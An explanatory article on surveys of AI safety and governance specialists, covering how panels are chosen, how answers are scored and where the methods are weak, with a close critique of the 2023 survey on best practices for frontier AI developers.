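# Surveys of AI safety and governance specialists on practices and priorities

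## What these surveys ask, and of whom

Specialist surveys in AI safety and governance poll people chosen for their work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety is the technical side of that work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or training them to refuse harmful requests. AI governance covers laws, standards and company policies. Most of the panels have between fifty and just under three hundred people, while the better-known polls of machine learning researchers in general reach thousands.

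Most of the questions concern frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 researchers have published surveys of specialists' views on what these companies should do, which safety measures work, which research deserves money and which strategic goals are worth pursuing. The surveys are meant for legislators, funders and the companies themselves.

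These surveys collect opinions because outcome data are scarce. A regulator can check whether seat belts save lives by comparing deaths in cars with and without them. Nobody can do that for a rule that requires a developer to stop training when a model shows a dangerous ability, because such rules are new, the models change within months, and the worst disasters the rules should prevent have not happened. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) reviewed published proposals for reducing risks from these models and found many frameworks but no systematic assessment of how well the measures in them work.

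Other fields faced this problem earlier and call their remedy expert elicitation, a structured way of consulting experts on a subject where knowledge is insufficient. Environmental health researchers use it when they cannot wait for better data, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the only ways to combine scientific knowledge in that situation. New risks are the typical case because there is little data on how likely they are or how much damage they would cause, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* points out in a study of New Zealand bays. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* acknowledges criticism of the method but still rates it among the best options for supporting policy when knowledge is limited.

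Most surveys of AI specialists ask for recommendations, unlike elicitations that ask experts for estimates. Later figures can show whether an expert came close in estimating how many people a pollutant would make ill, but no later event will settle whether she was right to recommend that developers commission audits. The surveys show what informed people would advise, and evidence that the advice works has to come from elsewhere.

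### Four kinds of question

Take third-party audits, in which a body independent of the developer assesses a model or the company. A researcher could ask a specialist about them in four ways:

- Should developers commission them?
- If the law required them and a competent regulator oversaw them, would they reduce the risk that someone uses a model to build a biological weapon?
- Would another $10 million for research on audit methods bring measurable progress?
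- Should funders back work towards a law that makes audits compulsory?

A specialist can think audits are good practice, doubt that auditors would catch a particular misuse, believe auditing methods could improve quickly, and expect any bill requiring them to fail, all without contradicting herself. So a claim that "experts support audits" needs to include the question they were asked.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked a panel what developers should do. Respondents read fifty statements about what "AGI labs", the paper's term for frontier developers, should do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) In the authors' simple model of how rules develop, companies try out different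 mechanisms, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. The authors mainly wanted to help best practices emerge, and a list of what specialists would recommend in general terms is useful for that purpose. It is much less useful for choosing between two practices, because respondents did not have to weigh drawbacks or say how much each practice would improve safety. The survey also did not ask respondents for their reasons.

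Uuk and colleagues asked about effects instead. Their respondents judged how well each of 27 measures would reduce each of four systemic risks, the EU AI Act's term for risks that the most capable general-purpose models pose to society or the market at large. The four include disruption of critical sectors, such as digital infrastructure, and harmful bias and discrimination. This design can show that a measure works well against one risk and badly against another, which a general question about whether the measure should be adopted would not. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. A policymaker who expects weak enforcement would therefore need to adjust their estimates down.

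Funders have a different problem. Without a ranking of research areas they may put their money into the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, or so O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, argue. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they split the question of what to fund in two:

- An area is *important* if solving its core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion.
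- It is *tractable* if about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

The sum and the deadline in this definition affect the answers. Even respondents who think a research area is vital will rate it as intractable if it needs ten years and a few hundred million dollars. A foundation with that kind of money should therefore not take a low score to mean that it couldn't make progress.

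AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* includes a looser version of the funding question. AE Studio, an organisation with a declared interest in neglected approaches, polled alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. It asked how promising they found various research directions, without specifying a budget or time limit. The answers don't show whether a respondent considered a direction promising because it matters or because it is moving fast.

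The questions about strategy are the furthest from laboratory work and concern what advocates, funders and governments should try to bring about. In its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is a specific aim that people pursue because they think it will reduce extreme risk from AI. It is narrower than "prevent AI accidents" and broader than a single project; a licensing law for developers would be an example. The think tank compared such goals to "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" in global health. It also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", the main high-level plan by which humanity might manage the arrival of very powerful AI and end up with lasting good outcomes.

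In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees a related question about whether their community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. Answers to strategic questions depend on both values and forecasts. Two people who want the same future will favour different goals if one expects AI to overtake human workers within five years and the other expects it in thirty. Both the summit organisers and Rethink Priorities also asked respondents when they expected AI of this kind and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so an analyst can at least check whether preferences vary with forecasts.

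One large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not fit neatly into any of these four descriptions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked how severe 24 risks are, who is most vulnerable to them and who is responsible for addressing them, but not which countermeasures would work. Their question about responsibility is closest to Schuett and colleagues' question about practices, but it concerns who should act rather than what the actor should do.

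| Year published | Body | Respondents | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI (Schuett and colleagues) | 51 of 92 invited | Which practices developers should adopt |
| 2023 (answers from late 2022) | Rethink Priorities | 107 of 229 invited | Which strategic goals to pursue |
| 2024 | AE Studio | About 125, open invitation | Which research is promising |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven and others (Uuk and colleagues) | 76 of 303 invited | How well a measure reduces a named risk |
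| 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (O'Brien and colleagues) | 53 of 515 invited | Which research to fund |
| 2026 (answers from February) | Organisers of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 who agreed to publication | Which strategic goals and fields need more resources |
| 2026 (June) | University of Queensland and others (Saeri and colleagues) | 272, of whom 214 finished all rounds | How severe risks are, who is vulnerable, who is responsible |

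Some polls are smaller. For instance, the organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum asked 54 AI safety experts about the field's shortages of talent and infrastructure, and summarised answers from 19 of them.

### How researchers choose the panel

Opinion pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters and use a thousand answers to estimate the views of millions within a known margin of error. There is no such list of AI safety specialists, so most of these surveys use a purposive sample, in which researchers pick respondents for their expertise. Schuett and colleagues chose organisations within each of several sectors (developers, universities, civil society and a mixed remainder), then experts within each organisation, and finally added individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by signs such as publications and the person's role. O'Brien and colleagues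 listed research areas and invited people who had written key publications in each.

A purposive sample can gather the right fifty people for a technical question, but it has no margin of error of the kind pollsters report. If 80% of a panel of fifty agree with a statement, forty people agree with it, and whether the result holds for the field depends on how well the researchers chose the panel. Some critics say that certain panels cover only one school of thought.

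The surveys also differ in whom they count as a specialist. Rethink Priorities wrote to people it believed to know about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, one that gives great weight to the far future. Uuk and colleagues invited experts on elections, critical infrastructure, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction alongside AI safety researchers, because they wanted knowledge of the risks as well as the models. Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk, and let people put themselves forward. AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on two internet forums and offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, so its panel consists mostly of self-selected forum readers.

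The response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number invited. It was 55% (51 of 92) for Schuett and colleagues, 25% for Uuk and colleagues, and about 10% for O'Brien and colleagues. AE Studio's survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the posts. Saeri and colleagues could calculate a rate only for the experts they reached by direct email or through other participants' nominations, of whom 163 of 826 (20%) answered.

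A low response rate biases a survey's results when the people who don't reply think differently from those who do. Uuk and colleagues could partly check for this because they knew whom they had invited. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who replied, and the researchers concede that they may have missed practical knowledge about what companies can do. Even a 100% response rate doesn't make up for a narrow invitation list, such as one limited to the researchers' acquaintances.

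A particular result can also rest on fewer respondents than the survey's headline number. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew, and kept an area in the analysis only if it had at least three ratings on each question. Saeri and colleagues likewise had experts assess only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

### How answers become scores

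Nearly all these surveys use a Likert scale, a fixed set of answers that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and that researchers score as numbers. Schuett and colleagues counted "strongly disagree" as −2, "somewhat disagree" as −1, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0, "somewhat agree" as 1 and "strongly agree" as 2. The mean score is the average. Suppose ten people rate the statement that developers should have an emergency plan. Six strongly agree, two somewhat agree, one is neutral and one somewhat disagrees:

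(6 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 10 = 1.3

O'Brien and colleagues use the same kind of scale but number it from 1 to 5, so these ten answers would average 4.3 on it. Adding three to the first survey's scores puts both sets on the same numbering, but the surveys' statements still differ.

A mean doesn't show how the answers are spread. Ten people who all somewhat agree produce a mean of 1.0, and so do seven who strongly agree, one who is neutral and two who strongly disagree. It therefore helps to see the share of respondents who chose each answer next to the mean. It also helps to know how a survey treats "I don't know" answers. Schuett and colleagues left them out of the averages, which is reasonable, but it means that the score for an unfamiliar practice comes only from people who felt able to judge it.

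The Delphi method, one of the oldest formal kinds of expert elicitation, surveys the same people over several rounds instead of once. Saeri and colleagues held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first, each expert gave ratings and, if willing, reasons. The researchers then showed everyone the distribution of ratings and the anonymous reasons, and each expert could keep or change their own ratings. For example, an expert who had rated developers "moderately responsible" for a risk might see that most of the panel had chosen "primarily responsible", read that developers set the defaults everyone else inherits, and raise the rating by one step. Or they might keep it and explain why. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others, and a second look lets people correct a rating that came from misreading a definition.

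A Delphi study needs a consensus rule, a stated threshold for deciding that the panel agrees. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. Suppose twenty experts use a scale from 1 to 5. If thirteen choose 4, three choose 3, three choose 5 and one chooses 1, the median is 4, 95% of the answers are within a point of it and 65% are on it, so the panel has reached consensus. If eleven choose 4, five choose 3 and four choose 5, all the answers are within a point of the median but only 55% are on it, so the panel has not reached consensus.

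Under such a rule, experts reach consensus when their answers are close together, wherever on the scale they fall. Twenty experts who all rate a group "minimally responsible" are in perfect consensus. O'Brien and colleagues instead gauge consensus by the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings scatter around their mean. Schuett and colleagues use the word in its everyday sense, to mean a large majority in favour.

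## Asking which safety practices developers should adopt: the 2023 survey

Schuett and colleagues collected survey responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. While the survey was open, US Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies to the White House to discuss AI risks. Such companies had no agreed best practices at the time, and the researchers wanted to find out which proposed practices already had broad support.

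### The panel and the questionnaire

The authors chose the 92 invitees by identifying sectors, then organisations within them, then individuals. They considered people's expertise and whether they were likely to be available and willing to take part.

Fifty-one people responded, a rate of 55.4%, which is high for a survey of AI experts. Twenty-five of them worked for developers, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, and some selected more than one sector. Developers' employees were therefore 49% of respondents; the paper reports 43.9% because it divides by the 57 sector selections instead of the number of people. Nobody reported working for a government, so *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), commissioned by the research evaluation publisher The Unjournal, mistakenly credits the survey with finding support across governments.

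The authors concede that they probably missed some leading experts and favoured people they already knew. They suggest that a future survey should include safety engineers, researchers who study organisations, and people from aviation and nuclear power, who have long experience of running dangerous technology.

Respondents had to answer 30 of the 50 statements and could skip the other 20. Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds a statement for someone who answered all 50. Answers were anonymous, and people gave their names in a separate questionnaire.

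The statements came from some developers' existing practices, their announced plans, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. A reviewer quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* thought this was circular, since developer staff may simply have endorsed a list taken from their own companies' practices. The scores give this worry little support. Red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, was already common at the big developers. Their staff gave it 1.76 on the scale from −2 to 2, while academics and people from civil society gave it 1.73. For monitoring how people use a deployed model, another existing practice, academics and people from civil society gave a slightly higher score than developer staff did. The list may still lean towards practices companies find acceptable, because one that no company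 had tried and no paper had proposed was unlikely to be included.

The researchers pre-registered the survey, publicly registering their analysis plan beforehand so that they could not quietly choose whichever test gave the most striking result. They list their few departures from the plan in an appendix. Some of the headline figures, such as the number of statements that a majority supported, were not in the plan, which is harmless for a simple count.

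The researchers also held a one-hour online workshop on 5 May, while the survey was still open. They invited the same 92 people, and 21 came to discuss how best practices could be created and put into effect. During the workshop, the researchers reminded everyone to fill in the questionnaire. The discussion could have influenced participants who responded afterwards, and the paper does not compare answers from before and after the workshop. The effect is probably small, given how high the agreement was, but researchers who want independent judgements should hold the workshop after the survey closes.

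### What the panel supported

The average score across all fifty statements was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with 49 of the statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28.

Seven practices each had the support of 98% of respondents, or all but one person. Five are at the top of the table below. The other two are monitoring deployed systems and their uses, and reviewing research internally for possible harms before publishing it.

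| Practice (developers should …) | Mean score | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | People asked who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.90 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
| Run dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 51 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 51 |
| Restrict who can use a model and how | 1.80 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
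| Commission external red teams | 1.76 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 51 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 92% | 4% | 0% | 51 |
| Comply with information security standards | 1.48 | 78% | 6% | 14% | 51 |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 1.39 | 81% | 5% | 11% | 37 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 84% | 14% | 0% | 51 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.06 | 78% | 10% | 4% | 51 |
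| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 1.00 | 57% | 6% | 25% | 51 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 78% | 8% | 3% | 36 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.90 | 73% | 10% | 6% | 51 |
| Let other developers' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 0.72 | 59% | 15% | 18% | 39 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing one | 0.64 | 57% | 16% | 11% | 37 |
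| Notify other developers before deployment | 0.44 | 42% | 13% | 16% | 38 |

The order at the top of the table means very little. One respondent strongly disagreed that developers should commission red teams, and without that answer red teaming would have averaged 1.84 and ranked third instead of fifth. A gap as wide as the one between red teaming and notifying other developers means more, because no single respondent could close it.

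The percentages count "I don't know" answers in the total, but the means leave them out. Only 57% of respondents agreed that developers should adopt enterprise risk management, a system for handling all of an organisation's risks together, but a quarter answered "I don't know", and 76% of the rest agreed. The authors suspect that many people did not recognise the term or the two frameworks the statement gave as examples, and they say they should have explained it better. They phrased the statement on security standards in much the same way, and its mean was 1.48, compared with 1.00 for enterprise risk management. The difference may reflect the unfamiliar name rather than the practice's merits.

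Other practices with many "I don't know" answers were notifying people whom a model will harm (22%), scrutiny by other developers (18%) and notifying other developers (16%). Notifying other developers was the only practice without majority support, and another 29% neither agreed nor disagreed with it. So nearly half of those who responded took no side, and few opposed it. The paper leaves open whether people thought such notice undesirable or merely unrealistic. If they thought it unrealistic, the paper suggests it may be more realistic than it looks, but the evidence is thin: OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which may not have been a coincidence.

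No statement drew much opposition. The most disputed, that developers should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one, was opposed by six of 37 respondents. The statement that developers should not open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to download) unless they can show that it is safe drew more opposition than its mean score of 1.25 suggests. Seven of 51 respondents disagreed with it, while 29 strongly agreed. Granting independent researchers access to deployed models had a similar mean (1.22), but only three people opposed it.

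Respondents also supported broad aims more than particular ways of achieving them. Restrictions on a model's use scored 1.80, compared with 1.33 for releasing models in stages and 1.19 for offering them only through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. The API statement was milder than the rest because it said only that developers should "strongly consider" the practice, and it might have scored even lower in the standard wording. The authors attribute these lower scores to the statements being too general, since the right way to release a model depends on circumstances, but elsewhere in the paper they suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Both explanations could be true of different statements, but there is no way to check because the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

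The statements also did not specify when developers should start. A respondent who agreed that developers should protect their systems as well as an intelligence agency does (1.40) might have meant within two years or only when AGI is near, and a company could comply with the second reading for a long time without doing anything.

The survey scores give little support to one of the authors' recommendations. They single out risk governance, the part of a company that oversees how it handles risk, and urge developers to consider an internal audit team, a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and enterprise risk management. The panel gave these four practices scores of 1.29, 1.38, 1.39 and 1.00, which are average or below average for the list. One of the Unjournal reviewers also found it hard to see how the conclusion followed from the results. The authors based it on their own check of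 public information, which suggested that developers had none of the first three practices. That is a reasonable basis for the advice, but it makes the advice the authors' own judgment rather than the 51 experts'. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both reviewers nonetheless rated the paper highly.

### What the list left out

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents could name missing practices, and they suggested fifty more. Some were variations on statements already in the survey, and two were slightly different versions of the same proposal, that developers should build realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. New suggestions included having developers protect whistleblowers, track how far their models could automate AI research, disclose where training data came from, let citizens' assemblies help decide what level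 of risk is acceptable, and limit possible harm to AI systems themselves in case some are sentient.

Only two specific practices came from more than one respondent, and two people suggested each. One was an internal review board. The other was a "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Several respondents also raised a broader theme, that developers need to balance profit against benefit to society. The low counts don't show weak support, because respondents didn't see each other's suggestions. Someone who never thought of whistleblowers might well have strongly agreed with a statement about them. Measuring support would require putting the new items to a panel, which the paper recommends for future surveys.

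At the workshop, participants gave some of the reasoning that the questionnaire could not capture. They described two kinds of obstacle to best practices. Some make it hard to work out what good practice is. For example, there were no accepted criteria for judging a model audit, and people disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive. Others would stop companies from following a practice even if everyone knew what it was. A developer may accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if its rivals do the same, and cooperation between rivals can break competition law. A company that finds and publishes a risk may also have its report used against it in court.

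Publishing the results of internal risk assessments scored 1.43. The statement exempted anything that would unduly reveal proprietary information or be dangerous in itself, but it made no exception for legal liability, which is probably the first objection a company lawyer would raise.

Several participants wanted an independent body to check whether developers followed the practices, partly because such a body could voice concerns more freely. Others suggested enforcing the practices through binding regulation or public pressure.

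### Did developer staff agree more than everyone else?

The statistics do not support the survey's most quotable finding about groups, that people who worked for developers supported the practices more than outsiders did. Schuett and colleagues report an average of 1.54 for developer staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and describe developer staff's differences from each of the other two groups as statistically significant. In *New Survey*, their summary for the Centre's website, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues say that the experts closest to the technology appear to agree most. The finding is appealing because it suggests that developers' own staff want stricter practices.

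The 2023 survey compared groups using the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the member of the first group scores higher (a tie counts as half). Suppose three developer employees have average scores of 1.8, 1.5 and 0.9, and two academics have 1.6 and 1.0. The first employee beats both academics, the second beats one and the third beats neither, so U is 3. That is half of the six pairs, so the groups look alike. The further U is from half the number of pairs, the stronger the evidence of a difference.

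Twenty-five developer employees and 13 academics make 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U cannot be higher than 325. The paper reports 325,295.

The test probably compared ratings rather than people. If every person rated all fifty statements, there would be 1,250 ratings from developer staff and 650 from academics. These make 812,500 pairs, well above the U of 325,295. The methods section supports this reading, as it describes a test for differences in "the overall population of responses across all items".

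This matters because the test assumes that observations are independent, and fifty ratings from one person are not. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" will do so repeatedly, and the test will count each tick as fresh evidence about developer staff in general. Under a standard formula, *n* ratings carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's ratings. If *r* were 0.2, a figure invented for this example, 1,250 ratings would be worth about 1,250 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 116 independent ones. A test that overcounts the data about tenfold will readily find a difference significant when chance could easily have produced it. The paper's p-value therefore cannot be trusted. It is given as below 0.001, which would mean that a difference this large would turn up less than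 once in a thousand surveys if the groups really agreed equally.

The U reported for the comparison with civil society, 1,106,715, is too high even if each rating is counted separately, because 25 and 13 people could produce at most 812,500 pairs of ratings. Either the figure is wrong or the test used different groups from the ones the paper describes.

The averages are also in doubt. The tables at the back of *Towards best practices in AGI safety* give each sector's mean score for every statement. Averaging each sector's fifty means gives 1.42 for developer staff, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, with academia highest. Weighting each statement by the number of people who rated it gives 1.44 both for developer staff and for academics and civil society combined. The tables list 11 academics and 11 people from civil society, while the text lists 13 of each, which may explain part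 of the discrepancy. It can't explain why developer staff average 1.54 in the text and about 1.4 in the tables, since both include 25 of them.

The appendix on the pre-registered plan does not resolve any of this. According to the appendix, the authors ran the Mann-Whitney tests as planned but dropped the planned regressions, which would have estimated the effects of sector and gender, because the sample was too small. The other test could produce such a tiny p-value from the same small sample only because it apparently counted each person up to fifty times. The authors do warn readers to treat significance with caution because the groups contain only 25, 13 and 13 people, but they do not mention the repeated ratings.

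So the survey offers no sound evidence that developer staff support these practices either more or less than outsiders do. A simple fix would be to average each respondent's scores and run the test on the 51 averages. Only the authors can do this, because they withheld the data on respondents' sectors to protect anonymity.

### Where the sectors differed on single practices

Differences on particular statements are more interesting than the overall averages, and they do not all run in the same direction.

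| Practice | Developer staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
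| Let other developers' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Developer staff were less supportive of pausing and of telling governments what they were doing, but much more supportive of letting researchers from rival companies examine their models. One possible interpretation is that companies prefer scrutiny from their peers to scrutiny from the state.

The researchers tested every statement for differences between sectors and found none that were significant. They used a chi-squared test, which compares the number of people in each answer category with the number expected if sector made no difference. Because fifty tests at the usual 5% threshold produce two or three false alarms on average, they applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, the next below 0.05 / 49, and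 so on. With groups this small, only a very large difference could pass, as the researchers acknowledge, so the lack of significant results mostly means that the survey could not have detected a difference.

A rough check gives little evidence that developer staff differ from academics and civil society combined. The gap between the two groups' mean ratings is more than twice its standard error, which indicates how far chance alone tends to move it, on just three of the fifty statements: pausing, notifying a state body and scrutiny by other developers. About that many would be expected by chance. The optional statement on scrutiny by other developers had only 12 raters from outside the companies, so three or four people with different views could have removed most of the gap.

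Of the three results, the one on pausing is most worth testing again. The published scores imply that 20 of the 22 academics and civil society respondents strongly agreed and two somewhat agreed. Developer staff, who would have to carry out a pause, also favoured it on the whole, but with more reservations. All three "I don't know" answers on notifying a state body came from developer staff. The statement deliberately left the body unnamed, which may have mattered more to the people who would have to notify it.

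"Developer staff" may also be too broad a label. Of the thirty-three respondents who agreed to be named, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI. The employers of the other developer staff are not public, so a difference between developers and outsiders could partly be a difference between one company and everyone else. The authors also looked for clusters of respondents with similar answers overall, but the four they found overlapped too much to count as separate groups.

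## Near-universal agreement and questions that leave out costs

The 2023 survey offers little help to a developer that can adopt only five new safety practices this year. Twenty of the fifty practices had more than 90% support, and the median answer, excluding "I don't know", was "strongly agree" for 33 of the fifty. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect, where answers bunch so close to the top of the scale that readers can't tell the items apart. Someone who strongly agrees that developers should have an emergency plan, but thinks dangerous capability evaluations matter ten times as much, can only answer "strongly agree" to both.

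### Why 1.9 and 1.8 are a tie

The survey's best-known figure, 98% support, means 50 people out of 51. If the 51 were a random sample from a much larger pool of similar specialists, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true support levels that fit the result) would run from about 90% to 99.7%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which suits shares close to 100%, because the usual textbook formula gives an upper limit of almost 102%. The most popular practices might therefore have no more support in the wider field than releasing models in stages, which 92% of the panel favoured. The researchers also picked the panel by hand, and the interval doesn't account for any bias this may have introduced.

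The mean scores don't separate the top-rated practices either. Assessing risks before deployment scored 1.90 and third-party audits scored 1.80, or 97 and 92 points out of a possible 102. If two separate groups had given these ratings, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.08 to 0.27, which includes zero.

Because the same people rated both practices, comparing each person's two answers could reveal smaller differences. But even if the answers lined up in the way most favourable to risk assessment, only five people would have rated it above audits, and none below. Chance could plausibly explain that result, since five tossed coins all land the same way about once in every sixteen tries.

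### Where the agreement comes from

Many of the statements use a vague word for the thing people disagree about. Respondents were asked whether developers should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause if "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities appear. A person who wants hardly any restrictions and a person who wants very strict ones can both strongly agree, because each decides what counts as appropriate. Nobody disagreed that a "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety rather than capabilities, but one respondent may have had 5% in mind and another 50%.

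Because the API statement was worded more mildly, someone who opposes API-only release can still agree that a company should "strongly consider" it. The score of 1.19 therefore measures support for considering the practice, and support for adopting it was probably lower.

How much lower is unknown, because every respondent saw the same wording. Pollsters measure such effects by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a sample. The effects can be sizeable even when the substance stays the same. In a 2005 poll cited in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them assist such patients in "committing suicide". A panel of 51 people is too small for a split test. With about 25 people in each half, and answers as varied as those on API access,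 a gap smaller than roughly 0.6 points could not be distinguished from chance. Researchers with small panels do better to test the wording in trial interviews beforehand.

The statements also leave out what the practices would cost. None gives a figure for lost revenue, delay or staff time, and few make it obvious who would lose out. One exception is the statement that developers should not deploy models much more capable than any existing model. The company with the best model would plainly lose sales by following it. This was also the most disputed of the fifty statements, which suggests that respondents weighed costs when they could see them, although it is only one item.

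Majority support for a policy can become minority support when the question mentions a downside. In January 2003, according to Pew Research Center, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% favoured it when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

AI polls often leave costs out too. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* polled 1,007 likely US voters on three statements about controlling advanced AI. It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Support differed by only four points, even though the second demand could halt the main project of several of the world's richest companies and the first might cost them little.

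For *AI Governance*, Fathom, a nonprofit that works on the subject, polled 2,036 Americans in early 2026. It first asked them to rate principles by importance, then restated the principles with a trade-off attached, and finally made them choose between competing principles. With no trade-off mentioned, 83% supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. Asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full US control over its own course, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control.

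Support for other principles in the same poll stayed high when the question named a drawback, with 87% for holding companies accountable "even if this creates liability risks" and 86% for verification "even if it slows innovation". Two surveys by the polling firm Change Research had similar results. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, from March 2025, found that 62% of US voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risk. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from February 2026, found that voters still favoured rules when the question said America might lose its lead.

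So mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support, and answers to a question that omits it don't show which majorities would remain if it were included. Even these polls don't specify the size of the drawback, since "slows innovation" could mean a delay of a week or a decade. They also surveyed the public rather than specialists, who may change their answers less because someone who works at a developer, for example, has probably already thought about what an audit costs.

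Some of the agreement could come from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than five decades of research have documented this bias. Acquiescence is probably a minor cause here. Pew Research Center notes that it is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. This panel consisted of experts filling in an online form. They also didn't agree with every statement, as only 42% agreed that developers should notify one another before deployment. However, *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey data, links acquiescence to taxing questionnaires, and answering fifty statements in a row may be taxing.

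The survey can't show whether people agreed out of habit, because agreeing always meant endorsing more caution. A few statements endorsing less caution would have helped, such as "A developer may release a powerful model without an outside audit if its own tests find nothing dangerous." People who agree with both that statement and the one on audits are either agreeing out of habit or reading carelessly.

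Methodologists often recommend replacing "agree" and "disagree" with answers that fit the question. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, contrasts "Do you agree or disagree that your health is good?" with "How good or bad is your health?" and cites several studies in which the second kind of question measured opinions better. But the evidence is mixed. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little proof that the change improves data quality, and Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, was surprised to find that the tailored answers were more positive on average than the agree/disagree ones. Tailored answers would also do little to prevent answers from clustering at the top of the scale, since a specialist who strongly agrees that developers should commission audits will probably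 also call audits "extremely important".

The last source of agreement was the list itself, which drew largely on companies' own practices and published proposals. People rarely publish proposals for safety practices that most of their colleagues would reject, so few items on the list were likely to be unpopular. Respondents suggested some additions that might have divided the panel, such as caps on the size of models. Including a few such items would show whether a panel is willing to reject a practice, and would provide a comparison for the popular ones.

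### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their survey had raised agreement, but they defended the result as "a feature, not a bug". They argued that a survey can establish which practices have broad support, and that others can then work out the details in longer discussions than a questionnaire allows.

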